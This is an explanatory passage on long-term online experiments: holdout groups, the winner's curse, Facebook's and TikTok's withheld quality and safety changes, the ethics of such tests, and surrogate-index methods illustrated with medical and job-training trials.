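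Effects on different metrics in the same experiment can also stabilize at different speeds. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* (Goli, Reiley and Zhang, 2024) reports a later Pandora test that ran for 18 months with more than seven million users. The effect on listening took more than a year to stabilize, but the effect on paid subscriptions took less than six months.

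In the 21-month test, most of the lost listening came from people using Pandora less often. About 40% of the loss came from people who did not listen at all in the final month, 42% from people who listened on fewer days, and 18% from people who listened less on the days they used it. Each extra ad per hour raised the share of listeners with a paid, ad-free subscription by 0.14 percentage points, but reduced the share who listened at all in the final month by 0.34 points.

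These losses don't necessarily mean that Pandora should have played fewer advertisements. One more per hour was an increase of about 28%, while listening fell by 2.1%. If the extra advertisements had earned as much as the others, Pandora's advertising revenue would have risen by about 25%. They might have earned much less, since Pandora already had slots it could not fill. The researchers' agreement with the company prevented them from publishing a full analysis of costs and benefits. But a long test can reveal a larger loss to users than a short one without giving the company a financial reason to prevent it.

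Goli and colleagues also checked whether Pandora could have reached the same answer without an experiment. They applied several standard statistical methods to the 18 million people in the control group, whose exposure to ads varied for ordinary reasons such as where they lived.

| Method | Effect of one more advertisement per hour on hours listened | Effect on days active |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized experiment | −2.1% | −1.9% |
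| Simple regression | −3.5% | −1.1% |
| Regression that adjusts for age, postcode and earlier use | −6.3% | −4.2% |
| Regression that uses differences in advertising between regions and age groups | −11.5% | −8.9% |
| Comparison of the same listeners before the test and in its final month | −6.6% | −2.4% |

The last method used only people who were active before the test began. Among those people, the experiment measured changes of −2.3% in hours and −2.1% in days, so the method's estimate was close for days but overstated the loss of hours almost threefold.

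One likely reason is that advertisers limit how often the same person hears an advertisement. People who listen for many hours use up the available advertisements and then hear fewer per hour. The analysis wrongly treats this as evidence that fewer advertisements cause people to listen for longer. Adjusting for age, postcode and earlier use made the estimate worse, and an analyst without the experiment could not have known this. The methods also gave the wrong direction for subscriptions, suggesting that more advertisements would lead fewer people to pay.

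### Effects that faded, grew or reversed

Pinterest, a site for saving and sharing images, spent more than a year testing badges, the small markers on an app's icon that signal something new. Sigerson and colleagues report that badges raised daily active users by 7% soon after the test began, but the effect later fell to 2.5%. A short test would have overstated the benefit almost threefold but still correctly predicted an increase. The number of daily active users doesn't measure whether people who opened the app because of a badge found anything they wanted.

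When YouTube made the recommendations on its home page more varied, more people watched at least one video a day, and the increase grew over a test of more than four months.

Reversals are rarer. Facebook tested a filter that sent people only the notifications it considered relevant. Time spent on Facebook initially fell, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. A short test with a strict guardrail on time spent could have led Facebook to reject a change that eventually increased it.

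YouTube had a similar result when it lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months had risen above that of a group without the change. The figures come from a YouTube employee's account in a 2017 book, so they are weaker evidence than Pandora's detailed results.

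Bing's test of a weaker ranking algorithm showed the opposite reversal, with sessions per user rising at first and then declining. A test that ended on the third day would have favoured the weaker algorithm. Song and colleagues concluded that people initially put more effort into finding what they needed, then gradually lost confidence in the search engine.

### What can go wrong in a long test

Running a test for longer does not guarantee a better estimate. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues, 2016) describes several problems Microsoft encountered, including lost cookies, survivorship bias and spurious trends. According to the paper, these problems can affect the results more than the change itself does.

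When someone clears their cookies, a site that identifies visitors by cookie treats that person as new and may assign them to the other group. If 5% of browsers lose their cookie each week, 51% of the original cookies remain after 13 weeks. Someone who learned to ignore advertisements in the treatment group can then carry that habit into the control group, which makes the two groups look more alike. People with several devices cause the same problem from the start. If everyone had two cookies with independent assignments, and each contributed equally to the effect, the measured difference between the groups would be half the true effect.

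Analysing only the cookies that survive doesn't solve this, because people who keep their cookies become less representative of all users as a test continues (Analytics Toolkit, *What does "Cookie Churn" mean?*). Accounts are more stable than cookies. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) adapted Google's design to LinkedIn by using member accounts instead. Accounts are less useful for a search engine, since many people search without signing in.

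Survivorship bias occurs when a change drives people away and the team studies only those who remain. In Pandora's test, a team that looked only at hours per active day would have missed about four-fifths of the lost listening. The listeners most bothered by ads may also leave first, so those who remain may seem more tolerant than the original group.

For totals such as hours, clicks or purchases, the team can avoid this bias by counting everyone who entered the test and recording a zero for those who have left. It can't do this for an average such as a satisfaction rating, because a missing answer is not a rating of zero. The team then has to assume that people go missing in the same way in both groups, which is unlikely if the change makes some of them leave.

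The groups can also affect each other. If people in a social network's treatment group post less, their friends in the control group have less to read, so both groups lose activity and the difference between them understates the harm. Pandora's listeners could have told friends about the extra advertisements, although Goli and colleagues consider any such influence negligible. They acknowledge that some listeners may have switched from the mobile apps to the website, where the test did not change the advertising, and that this would make the measured effect too small.

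Some long-term effects involve people outside the experiment. Hohnhold and colleagues point out that randomizing users can't show how advertisers or website owners will respond to a change. Similarly, if YouTube demotes tabloid videos for a small sample of viewers, the videos' creators have little reason to make something else, and may not do so until YouTube demotes the videos for everyone.

The change being tested may not stay the same for a year either. Teams keep refining a new design, and a ranking algorithm keeps learning from new data even if nobody edits it. Sigerson and colleagues note that the result then measures the effect of a sequence of versions, and they list isolating the final version's effect as an unsolved problem.

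Long tests also tie up users that other experiments could need and can delay the launch of new features, according to Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*. They studied two long experiments on the Chinese messaging service WeChat, each with more than a million users. While a test runs, one group goes without the better version. If the change is harmful, the treatment group is exposed to it for months, and the harm may become clear only after some of those users leave.

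## Holdout groups that go without many changes, and what they cost the people in them

A platform that releases dozens of changes every quarter cannot run a separate long test on each one. It can measure their combined effect by keeping a holdout group, usually 1% to 5% of users, on the old version of the product for a quarter or longer.

### How a quarterly holdout works

A typical design has four steps:

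1. At the start of the quarter, a program randomly picks the holdout, say 5% of users, and keeps them out of all new tests and launches.
2. Teams test and release changes as usual among the other 95%.
3. At the end of the quarter, analysts compare the two groups on the company's main metrics.
4. The company gives the held-out users all the changes and draws a new group for the next quarter.

The comparison gives the combined effect of everything released. If people in the holdout average 20.0 visits in the last month and everyone else averages 20.6, the quarter's changes together raised visits by 3%.

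Drawing a new group each quarter lets engineers delete the old code and stops the same people from falling years behind. It also spreads the burden across more people, since with a fresh 5% each time, about 19% of users will spend at least one quarter of the year in a holdout.

A small holdout group makes the estimate noisy. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018), a paper from LinkedIn, notes that the variance of a comparison is proportional to 1/(q × (1 − q)), where q is the share of users in one of the groups. If an equal split of all users gave a standard error of 0.10%, a 5% holdout would give 0.23% and a 1% holdout 0.50%. The 1% holdout would easily detect a combined gain of 3%, but it would miss a loss of 0.5% more than 80% of the time.

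Changes released late in the quarter also have little time to take effect. If launches are spread evenly over 13 weeks and the part of each effect still to appear halves every four weeks, only about 60% of the eventual total will be visible at the end of the quarter. Keeping the holdout group for another four weeks without new launches raises that to 80%.

Everyone outside the holdout also takes part in the quarter's tests, including tests of changes that turn out badly. Their average therefore combines the benefit of the launches with the harm from the failed experiments. A company can separate the two by adding a "winners only" group, which receives every change that launches but never takes part in a test. Suppose the holdout listens for 10.00 hours a month, the winners-only group for 10.30 and everyone else for 10.24. Then the launches raised listening by 3%, and testing lowered it by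 about 0.6%.

### Why launch results add up to too much

When teams add up the gains they measured at launch, the total usually exceeds the gain the holdout later shows. This can happen without any cheating, because teams launch the changes whose estimates came out high, and some of those estimates were high by luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Take a change that truly raises a metric by 0.5%, in a test with a standard error of 0.5%. The team launches it only if the result is statistically significant, which requires an estimate above 1.96 × 0.5%, or 0.98%. The estimate clears that bar 17% of the time, and whenever it does, it is nearly double the truth or more. The average estimate among the launched changes is:

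average launched estimate = true effect + standard error × φ(c) / (1 − Φ(c))

Here c is the distance from the true effect to the bar in standard errors, (0.98 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.96. φ(c) is the height of the standard normal curve at c, and 1 − Φ(c) is the area under the curve to the right of c. The result is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.252 / 0.169, or about 1.25%, two and a half times the true effect.

If a company tests 60 such changes in a quarter, about ten will launch. Their launch results add up to 12.5%, but their true effects add up to 5%, which is about what a holdout would measure.

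Changes that have no effect also widen the gap. About 2.5% of them pass the same threshold by chance, with an average apparent gain of 1.17%, but they add nothing to the holdout's result. Larger tests reduce the exaggeration. With four times as many users, the standard error in the example falls to 0.25%, about half of the changes launch, and the average estimate for a launched change is 0.69%.

A holdout avoids the winner's curse because nobody used its data to choose what to launch. But the results of separate tests can add up to more than the launches' combined effect for other reasons too. A reminder email and a badge on the app's icon may bring back the same person, so each test records an extra visitor, but launching both gains only one. Early gains can also fade. The size of the gap between the summed test results and the holdout's estimate does not, on its own, show how much each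 cause contributed.

Selection can explain a holdout result close to zero, since a company may have launched a series of changes that do nothing, but it can't explain a clear loss. A clear loss means that at least one change did harm or that some changes work badly together.

### Team goals and LinkedIn's warning

Some companies use holdouts to set targets for teams. Cunningham and colleagues describe targets that a team has to meet over 6 to 12 months. Each is measured as the difference in impressions (the number of items people see), daily active users or content quality between people who got the team's features and a holdout that did not. A team with such a target gains nothing by launching a feature that only did well in its test by luck, because the luck will not reappear in the holdout comparison.

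But if the metric is flawed, so is the goal. A team that has to raise impressions could meet its target by showing people more clickbait, and the holdout would correctly confirm that impressions went up.

LinkedIn, which ran over 5,000 experiments a year, mostly discouraged long holdouts for single features. Its teams would release a feature to nearly everyone and keep a small group, such as 5%, without it for over a month. Xu and colleagues observed that these holdouts were becoming more popular, but that in most cases a team left one running for a long time and eventually ended it "without any learning." They advised teams to start one only with a clear objective, and listed three situations that justify it:

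- The effect of the feature changes for a long time after launch, as with recommendations of people to connect with.
- People need time to discover the feature, so a short test finds no effect even though the team expects one later.
- The short test found a large effect on a major business metric, and the company needs to know whether the effect will last before it includes the gain in its financial forecasts.

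The same warning applies to holdouts that cover many changes. If the company would keep every change regardless of the result, the held-out users go without those changes just so the company can present a number.

LinkedIn objects partly because engineers have to keep two versions working, and because people who spend a long time with a worse product are more likely to leave for good. Xu and colleagues also point out that a test on a smaller group can lose more money if it runs longer. If a change lowers revenue by 1%, showing it to 10% of users for two weeks costs more than showing it to half of them for two days, because the first test affects 1.4 days' worth of traffic (10% × 14) and the second affects 1.0 (50% × 2). The 10% group would also be too small to detect the loss.

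The same arithmetic applies when the company withholds an improvement. A 5% holdout lasting 90 days withholds it from 4.5 days' worth of traffic, compared with 3.5 days' worth in a week-long test with an equal split. The company often loses little revenue. If a quarter's launches gradually raise revenue per user by 5%, the average gain over the quarter is 2.5%, and withholding it from 5% of users costs the company about 0.13% of the quarter's revenue. Lost revenue may be the most important cost of withholding a shop's new checkout page, but it doesn't measure what happens to people left without a safety feature.

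### One result for many changes

A holdout measures the combined effect of all released changes on each metric. If nine launches each raise retention by 0.1% and a tenth lowers it by 0.6%, the holdout shows a gain of about 0.3%, and the company has no reason to suspect a problem. Even if the total is negative, analysts cannot tell from the comparison which change to withdraw. Testing every combination of ten changes would take 1,024 groups.

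The date when the gap between the groups opened is only a weak clue to which change caused it, because a loss that becomes visible in week ten may have started with a launch in week three. Removing one suspected change at a time for a new random group and checking whether the metric recovers is more reliable. Companies can also narrow the search by giving each team or product its own holdout, although each additional holdout takes more users out of the normal product.

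In what Sigerson and colleagues call a cumulative holdback, a company keeps adding changes to the version under test. This makes the result harder to interpret, as it does in a long test of a single feature, because someone who joined in the ninth month has used a different sequence of versions from someone who joined in the first. Short tests of each change might help to separate their effects, but the paper leaves open whether they can, and how to find which changes strengthen or cancel each other.

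The product that the holdout group sees can change too, because a recommendation algorithm may learn from everyone's data. People in the holdout may then get recommendations based on how others behave with features the holdout lacks. Training a separate copy on the holdout's data alone would prevent this, but a copy that learns from 1% of users may perform worse because it has less data. Sigerson and colleagues warn that such separation can make the experiment differ from what happens after launch.

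Long experiments also tend to leave out the changes with the largest effects, because teams usually end ordinary tests early when an effect is very large in either direction.

### Facebook's minimum integrity holdout

The most striking published result from a holdout comes from Facebook. Its ranking algorithm orders posts mainly by how likely each person is to engage with them, then adjusts the order with quality terms, which lower the scores of posts that Facebook considers poor. Facebook randomly assigned some users to a version of the algorithm with fewer quality terms. It called this the minimum integrity holdout, using "integrity" to mean its work against deceptive and harmful content.

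After one month, these people were more active than everyone else on most metrics. They had about 0.4% more impressions, according to an internal 2019 Facebook document that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The biggest effect came from two of the missing terms, one that lowered the ranking of clickbait (headlines that promise more than the article delivers) and one that lowered the ranking of ad farms (websites that exist mainly to show advertisements).

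After two years, the effect had reversed, and the people with fewer quality terms were less active overall. Cunningham and colleagues take this from a 2023 book by Jeff Horwitz and don't say how large the decline was.

An ordinary test of the same change would have favoured removing the quality terms, and so would a one-month holdout like LinkedIn's. A team with a six-month goal for impressions might have been rewarded for removing them, depending on when the reversal came, which the two published dates don't establish. Of the four kinds of check, only a very long holdout could measure this loss directly.

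The later result has no reported effect size or confidence interval, and Facebook presumably kept revising its ranking during those two years, so the comparison covers a series of versions of it. Activity is also only one consequence of seeing more clickbait, and the holdout did not establish what the articles led people to believe or whether they felt worse off.

Facebook's quality terms had a short-run downside that any two-week test could detect and a long-run benefit that took up to two years to appear. Staff who wanted to keep the terms could use the holdout as evidence that these protections were also good for the business. To get that evidence, Facebook showed people in the holdout more of what it considered low-quality content for at least two years.

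### Chronological feeds

Several platforms have run long experiments in which a random group gets a roughly chronological feed instead of one ranked by predicted engagement. Twitter began its experiment in 2016, the year it switched to engagement ranking, and was still using it to produce results for a 2022 paper by Bandy and Lazovich. People in the chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

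Cunningham and colleagues collected these results:

| Experiment | Effect of the chronological feed on use | Effect on content |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, from 2016 | 38% fewer impressions a day | Share of "marginally abusive" impressions up 8% |
| Facebook, 2018 | Time spent down 3% after 10 days and still falling | Not reported |
| Facebook, 2020 | Time spent down 20% on average over three months | Share of "untrustworthy" impressions up 70% |
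| Instagram, 2020 | Time spent down 10% on average over three months | Share of "untrustworthy" impressions up 20% |

These figures compare two complete ranking systems, so they don't isolate the effect of predicting engagement on what people see. The normal feed also uses quality terms, which a simpler feed may lack. Platforms usually kept some filters for quality and variety in the chronological feeds too, so those groups did not get a pure list of recent posts.

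The share of abusive or untrustworthy posts also gives a different impression from the total number. On Twitter, the chronological group saw only 0.62 times as many posts as the other group, and the abusive share was 1.08 times as large, so these people saw about a third fewer abusive posts a day. On Facebook, if the number of posts fell in line with time spent, the total number of untrustworthy posts would have risen by 36%. Whether a holdout protects or harms the people in it can thus depend on the platform and on whether the share or the total matters more.

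The workshop participants also said that the losses in time spent and retention lasted for months or years. That is a strong argument for the ranked feed if a company's goal is retention, but it is weaker evidence of what is good for users, because people who use an app less may have wanted to use it less.

### The safety change TikTok withheld

In August 2026, Bloomberg Businessweek reported on a confidential TikTok document about a holdout group that went without a safety change. TikTok had handed the document over in litigation and a court had sealed it, so the published details come from Bloomberg's reporting and from later stories and court filings that draw on it.

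In 2021, TikTok changed its recommendation algorithm to break up feeds that had filled with similar, potentially harmful videos. It kept 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, on the old version. This "backtest," as TikTok called it, ran for up to a year, according to *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company wanted to know whether the safer feed made people use the app less.

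One of the people in the holdout was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York. *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026) reports that TikTok randomly selected his account on 25 January 2022. He died by suicide within a month.

In a 14-page document written in March 2023, TikTok reviewed the 7,563 videos he saw in his last two weeks, about 540 a day. It classed 73% as within the platform's rules but having themes such as sadness or personal struggles, and almost 10% as breaking the rules. It attributed what he saw partly to the experiment, and said the protections against filter bubbles did not apply to his account "by design." It described deciding how many people to affect as "a delicate balance" between safety and the ability to measure daily active users and other core metrics.

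These details are strong evidence that TikTok withheld the change deliberately and wanted to measure its effect on use. They do not show that the change would have prevented his death, or even how different his feed would have been. Knowing that requires comparing the feeds of similar people in both groups, which TikTok could do because it had randomly assigned groups of millions.

A TikTok spokesperson told Businessweek that the company was "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users" and invested heavily in finding and removing content that breaks its rules. The reply did not address most of the videos in the review, which broke no rules. The withheld change targeted the accumulation of such videos.

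### The senators' questions

In a letter to TikTok's executives on 19 August, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal accepted that companies commonly test whether a safety measure works (U.S. Senate, 2026). They objected that TikTok seemed to be testing how much the measure reduced engagement, and that it had included minors. They also pointed out that when TikTok announced in December 2021 that it was testing ways to avoid recommending clusters of similar content, it did not mention the people going without the protection.

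The letter's 13 questions are a fair list of what outsiders would need to judge the experiment. The senators asked for its start and end dates, the number of minors in each group, every metric TikTok used, and the full results, including how well the change reduced exposure to harmful content. They asked whether TikTok had assessed the risks beforehand and whether it had considered leaving minors out. They also asked for a list of every US experiment since 2019 that had withheld a safety feature, and whether any that included minors were still running.

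The senators set a deadline of 1 September. TikTok did not respond to Carville's request for comment on the letter. The senators' account of the experiment relies on Bloomberg's story, so it is not independent confirmation of the facts.

Blackburn and Blumenthal used the case to argue for their Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. A Senate committee advanced the bill on 5 August. Reddick (2026), in *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*, considered it unlikely to pass in that session of Congress because lawmakers still disagreed about the reasonable-care requirement.

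### New York's "placebo" allegations

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued TikTok in 2024 and added claims about its experiments in an updated complaint at the end of August 2026. A judge ordered the updated complaint unsealed, and it became public on 7 October. It repeats the account of the backtest and also alleges that TikTok gave some people a safety tool that did nothing.

The tool was Algo Refresh, which TikTok offered to people who wanted to reset their recommendations. New York alleges that in 2023 TikTok repeatedly selected thousands of people who had tried to use it, including teenagers and children, and left their feeds unchanged while letting them believe the reset had worked. *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026) reports that TikTok allegedly compared them with people who got the working tool, to see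 how the tool affected time on the app and advertising revenue.

According to the complaint, a product manager at TikTok objected internally that the tool was meant to give people transparency and control, and wrote that a placebo group "completely conflicts with that." The state also alleges that the working version changed recommendations only temporarily, although TikTok had presented it as a reset.

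TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations, which include the placebo claims. In a court filing, it confirmed that its tests may leave part of its traffic with "the original experience," but denied that this makes the platform less safe for those people, as Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026) reports. The company also said that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features to see how they work in the real world.

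These were still allegations when the complaint became public, and the case was pending. In September, TikTok had agreed to pay Alabama up to $300 million and to change how its app works for teenagers there, but that settlement ended Alabama's case and did not resolve the New York claims.

People who choose to reset their feed differ from those who don't, perhaps because they are already unhappy with it, so comparing the two groups would be misleading. Randomly giving people who press the button either a real reset or a placebo makes the groups comparable. The placebo also removes the effect of believing that the feed has changed.

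But the company could randomize who sees the button, and compare everyone who was offered it with everyone who was not. Nobody would get a false confirmation, but the test would need many more people. If 5% of people use the button, the average effect across everyone offered it is a twentieth of the effect on those who use it. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, so the test needs about 400 times as many people. A platform with over 100 million users might manage that for a large effect. To detect a smaller effect, it could ask volunteers to join a study in which some of them will get the reset later. Medical trials use placebos in a similar way, with participants who know they might receive one.

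The alleged placebo test therefore raises an objection that an ordinary holdout does not. A person given a dummy safety tool has asked for help and has reason to stop looking for help elsewhere, while a person in a holdout only goes without a change they have never heard of.

### The case for a control group

Platforms have good reasons to test safety features on some people before giving them to everyone. Many of these features do nothing, like TikTok's screen-time dashboard, and a platform that never compares users with and without them may keep promoting them for years. Others could do harm. For example, a filter that removes videos about depression might also remove videos in which people describe recovering from it. If nobody knows which version is better, choosing at random who gets the new one is as fair as any other gradual release.

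Medical researchers have a similar standard, called equipoise. A trial may assign patients to different treatments if experts are genuinely uncertain which is better for the patients. In the TikTok case, the uncertainty Bloomberg's report describes was about daily use of the app, not about what was better for users. A company's uncertainty about how much a protection will hurt its business is no reason for users to go without the protection.

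This is worse in a backtest because the company has already decided to launch the change. In an ordinary A/B test, which comes before that decision, the company can still say that it does not know whether the change is good. TikTok had already acted on the view that the protection was worth having by giving it to 90% of users. It could still have been uncertain how well the protection worked, but that uncertainty would justify a test designed to measure its effect on exposure to harmful videos.

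Such a test could also have been short. A few days of people's feeds should be enough to tell whether an algorithm breaks up clusters of similar videos, but the effect on daily active users can take months to appear. So when a safety holdout lasts a year, it is probably because the business question requires it.

The size of the group deserves the same scrutiny. Suppose half of the users open an app on a given day, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.1 percentage points. Chou's formula includes a factor of two because it assumes groups of equal size, but that factor falls to almost one if the comparison group is much larger:

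n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.001² ≈ 2 million people

A holdout of 15 million could detect a change of about 0.04 points, but that extra precision would require 13 million more people to go without the protection. A company might want a larger group to study particular ages or regions, but it should have to justify this before the test begins, and it could still leave out minors.

One could argue that Facebook's holdout was also wrong by this standard, since the company withheld protections it had already adopted. The main difference is the severity of the likely harm. A feed with somewhat more clickbait wastes people's time and may mislead them, and two years of it could reasonably be called a serious harm, but Facebook had little reason to expect it to endanger anyone's life. The senators' letter describes an October 2021 congressional hearing at which they confronted TikTok with reports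 of children being drawn into content about eating disorders and other harmful subjects. Withholding a protection meant to prevent that kind of harm, in order to get better data, is much harder to defend.

### When to stop

Before starting a holdout, a company should write down the question it wants to answer, the longest the holdout will run, and what it would do differently after each possible result. If no result would change its plans, it should not start. For routine changes to design or ranking, the company can end the holdout on the planned date, or earlier if the confidence interval is narrow enough to settle the decision.

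Holdouts that withhold safety changes need stricter rules. The company should end the holdout as soon as it has reasonable evidence that the change prevents serious harm, even if the effect on retention is still unclear. It should not wait for the usual 95% confidence, because losing some data by stopping too early is much less serious than leaving people exposed to harm by stopping too late.

Checking the results every day makes false alarms more likely, but sequential tests can limit that risk. LinkedIn uses one to decide whether to show a new feature to more people. Xu and colleagues set it to accept up to a 20% chance of letting a risky feature through but only a 1% chance of wrongly holding back a safe one, because LinkedIn could quickly identify bad experiments by other means. For a holdout that withholds a protection, the company should do the reverse and tolerate many false alarms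 to avoid missing real harm.

Since averages can miss rare but severe harm, the company should also watch individual accounts. A safeguard that breaks up clusters of harmful videos has to detect them, so the company can run the same detector on the holdout's feeds and move anyone with a dangerous pattern to the protected version. Analysts would still count these people in the holdout, which would make the measured difference between the groups smaller than the protection's full effect. But an account like the one in TikTok's review would get the protection while its owner was still using it.

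## How a surrogate index predicts a long-term effect from early data

Long tests and holdouts measure slow losses directly, but they take months, and some people use the worse version in the meantime. A surrogate index is meant to estimate the long-term effect within weeks. Analysts use past data to learn how early outcomes, such as visits in the first two weeks, relate to a later one, such as active days six months later. They then apply that relationship to the early results of a new experiment.

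### Surrogates in medicine

Medical researchers faced this problem first. A trial that counts deaths may need thousands of patients and many years, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, like blood pressure or tumour size. In the 1980s, some researchers accepted such a measure as a substitute if it correlated well enough with the outcome they cared about.

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a much stricter standard. A test for a difference between treatments on the surrogate must also be a valid test for a difference on the true outcome. In practice, this means that once researchers know how a patient's surrogate has developed, knowing which treatment the patient received must not improve their prediction of the true outcome. With W for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the true outcome, a simplified version is:

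P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

The surrogate must also help to predict the outcome, or a change in it would mean nothing.

Whether a measure meets this standard depends on the treatments being compared. In Prentice's example, blood pressure readings may be a good surrogate for heart disease in a trial of blood pressure drugs, but probably not in a trial of drugs that lower cholesterol. By the same reasoning, clicks might be an adequate surrogate when a platform tests faster pages but a poor one when it tests new headlines.

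The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed how badly a surrogate can fail. Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and several drugs suppress these beats. To find out whether the drugs also prevent deaths, doctors gave them to 2,309 patients. The extra beats subsided in 1,727 of them, and the doctors randomly assigned these patients to continue with a drug or switch to a placebo. So the drugs had already improved the surrogate in everyone who entered the comparison.

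Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), as did 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%), according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). The drugs were supposed to prevent cardiac arrests and deaths from arrhythmia, but there were 33 non-fatal cardiac arrests and arrhythmia deaths among patients taking them and 9 among those taking the placebo. The researchers stopped this part of the trial. In the final analysis, which Journal Watch summarized, 63 of 755 patients taking the drugs and 26 of 743 taking the placebo had died.

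Both drugs would have looked successful in a trial that counted only extra heartbeats. Extra beats did correlate with sudden death, but the drugs also affected survival in some way that the count did not capture.

### The method and its assumptions

One response to this problem is to use several surrogates, so that together they cover more of the ways a treatment can work. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, a paper that first circulated in 2019, set out how to combine them:

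1. Take past data that record each person's surrogates (S), characteristics from before any treatment (X) and long-term outcome (Y). These data don't have to come from an experiment.
2. Fit a model of the average long-term outcome for people with given surrogates and characteristics: μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]. This is the surrogate index.
3. Use the model to predict the long-term outcome of everyone in the new experiment.
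4. Compare the average predictions in the two groups:

estimated long-term effect = average μ(S, X) in treatment − average μ(S, X) in control

If the model is linear, the team can predict the long-term effect by multiplying the effect on each surrogate by its coefficient and adding the results. Suppose that, in past data, each extra active day in the first fortnight goes with 0.8 more active days in month six, and each extra saved item with 0.05 more. If a new design adds 0.05 active days and 0.4 saved items per person, the index predicts a gain of 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.4, or 0.06 active days in month six. The team doesn't have to debate how much weight to give a saved item, because the weight comes from the past data.

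The estimate is correct only if three assumptions hold. In the formulas, ⊥ means "is independent of", and the conditions after the vertical bar are held fixed.

1. Random assignment: W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) | X. Here Y(1) and S(1) are the outcomes a person would have with the change, and Y(0) and S(0) the outcomes without it. An A/B test satisfies this by design.
2. Surrogacy: W ⊥ Y | S, X, among people in the experiment. This is Prentice's criterion applied to the whole set of surrogates. It rules out any path from the treatment to the long-term outcome that bypasses them.
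3. Comparability: P ⊥ Y | S, X, where P indicates whether a person comes from the experiment or the past data. People with the same surrogates and characteristics must have the same distribution of long-term outcomes in both. The past data must also include people like those in the experiment.

For example, a new competitor could break comparability by making people who visit five times a week more likely to leave than they were last year.

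Athey and colleagues prove that these assumptions can't be tested with the data the method uses. Checking surrogacy requires data on both the treatment and the long-term outcome for the same people, but the past data don't include the treatment and the new experiment doesn't include the long-term outcome.

### The job-training test

Athey and colleagues tested the index on an experiment whose long-term result they already knew. The experiment studied GAIN, a California program that helped welfare recipients find work in the late 1980s. In Riverside County, it had 4,405 people in the program and 1,040 in a control group. Over the next nine years, the program raised the share of people in work by an average of 6.4 percentage points (standard error 1.2).

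The researchers tried to reproduce this figure without using Riverside's long-term outcomes. They used past data on 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had received the program there. Their surrogates were employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first few quarters.

| Quarters of early data | Average effect on employment so far (points) | Nine-year effect predicted by the index (points) | Standard error of the prediction |
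|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 | 0.7 |

With six quarters of data, the index came close to the true effect seven and a half years early. Assuming that the early effect lasted would have given an estimate of 11.7 points, almost double the true effect, because the benefit faded. The index's standard error was half that of the nine-year experiment, although the paper's abstract reports a reduction of only 35%.

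With only one quarter of data, the index's estimate was too low, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 1.7 points, far below 6.4. The effect on employment was still growing, and surrogates measured over one quarter could not reflect jobs that people had yet to find.

Since the researchers had the complete data, they could test the assumptions. With surrogates from one quarter, employment was still 5.2 points higher among people in the program than among people in the control group with the same surrogates and characteristics, so the surrogacy assumption clearly failed. With surrogates from six quarters, the gap was 0.4 points, which chance could easily explain.

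The comparability assumption held up less well. Even with six quarters of surrogates, people in Riverside worked 1.1 points less than similar people in the other counties, a statistically significant difference. The index's estimate may have stayed accurate because an error that affects the treatment and control groups equally cancels out when one average is subtracted from the other. Comparability failures cause more error when the past data misstate how much the long-term outcome changes with the surrogates.

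Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of surrogates that have worked for particular kinds of program. That suits job training, where the four counties ran versions of the same program and measured the same outcomes. But a platform may want one index for tests of headlines, notifications and prices, which can affect retention in different ways.

### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve a surrogate that is good for the long-term outcome and still make that outcome worse. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named this the surrogate paradox and showed that it can happen even with surrogates that meet several formal criteria from the medical literature.

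Suppose a news app's past data show that each extra click in the first two weeks adds 0.02 active days in month six. A team then tests misleading headlines, which add two clicks per person. The headlines also make people trust the app less, which reduces their active days in month six by 0.10 but doesn't affect their clicks during the test.

index prediction = 2 × 0.02 = +0.04 days

true effect = 2 × 0.02 − 0.10 = −0.06 days

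The index supports a launch that will reduce activity. It estimates the value of clicks correctly but omits the loss of trust.

Collecting more past data makes the prediction more precise but does not correct its error. Suppose the 0.02 estimate has a standard error of 0.002, and the team knows the effect on clicks exactly. The 95% confidence interval for the predicted effect is then 0.04 ± 0.008. With 100 times as much past data, the interval shrinks to 0.04 ± 0.0008, which is still far from the true effect of −0.06.

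The team could improve the prediction by adding a surrogate that responds to the loss of trust, such as how often people leave an article within ten seconds. Suppose that in the refitted model each click adds 0.03 days and each quick exit subtracts 0.05, and that the headlines add 1.8 quick exits per person. The prediction becomes 2 × 0.03 − 1.8 × 0.05, or −0.03 days. The index now has the right sign, though it predicts only half of the loss.

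Athey and colleagues make the same point with a clickbait advertisement. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them were more likely to buy. A clickbait advertisement gets clicks without making anyone more interested in the product, so an index based on clicks alone overstates the advertisement's effect on sales. Including time spent on the seller's website would probably reduce the error. But to choose such a surrogate, the team has to anticipate how the change might do harm, much as it does when choosing a counter-metric.

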